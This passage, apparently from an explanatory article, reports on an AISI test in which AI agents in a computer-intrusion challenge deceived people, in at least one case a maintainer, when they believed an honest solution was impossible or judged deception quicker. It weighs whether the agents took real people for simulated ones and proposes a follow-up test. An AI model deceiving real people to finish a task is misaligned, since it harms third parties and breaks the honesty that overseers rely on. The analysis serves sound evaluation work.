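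As in the July attack, some agents had reason to think they could not succeed honestly. Errors in several prompts led them to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But AISI says this does not explain all the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. In those runs, a planner might have judged deception to be quicker, or a persistent agent might have tried many approaches at once.

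Other restraints held. None of the agents tried to break out of the isolated system they were running on or attack AISI's other systems, though agents often explore their surroundings in such tests. It is unclear how much this shows restraint, because they already had internet access and escaping might not have helped them find a solution.

The conditions of the test also make it hard to say which restraints the agents broke. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do. It had not told the agents to keep away from real people, because it had assumed their alignment training made this unnecessary. The challenge was to break into computers, and an agent might have treated the whole exercise as a simulation, including the people it wrote to. AISI's evidence on whether this happened is mixed so far.

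If the agent thought the maintainer was fictional, its restraint against deceiving people failed to apply, much as the CoinRun agent's goal did when the coin moved. Repeating the challenge with an explicit warning that everyone outside the simulated network is real, and with safe stand-ins for those people, would help show whether the agent had misread the situation or knowingly overridden the restraint. Stopping after the warning would suggest that it had misread the situation, and continuing to deceive people would suggest that it had overridden the restraint.
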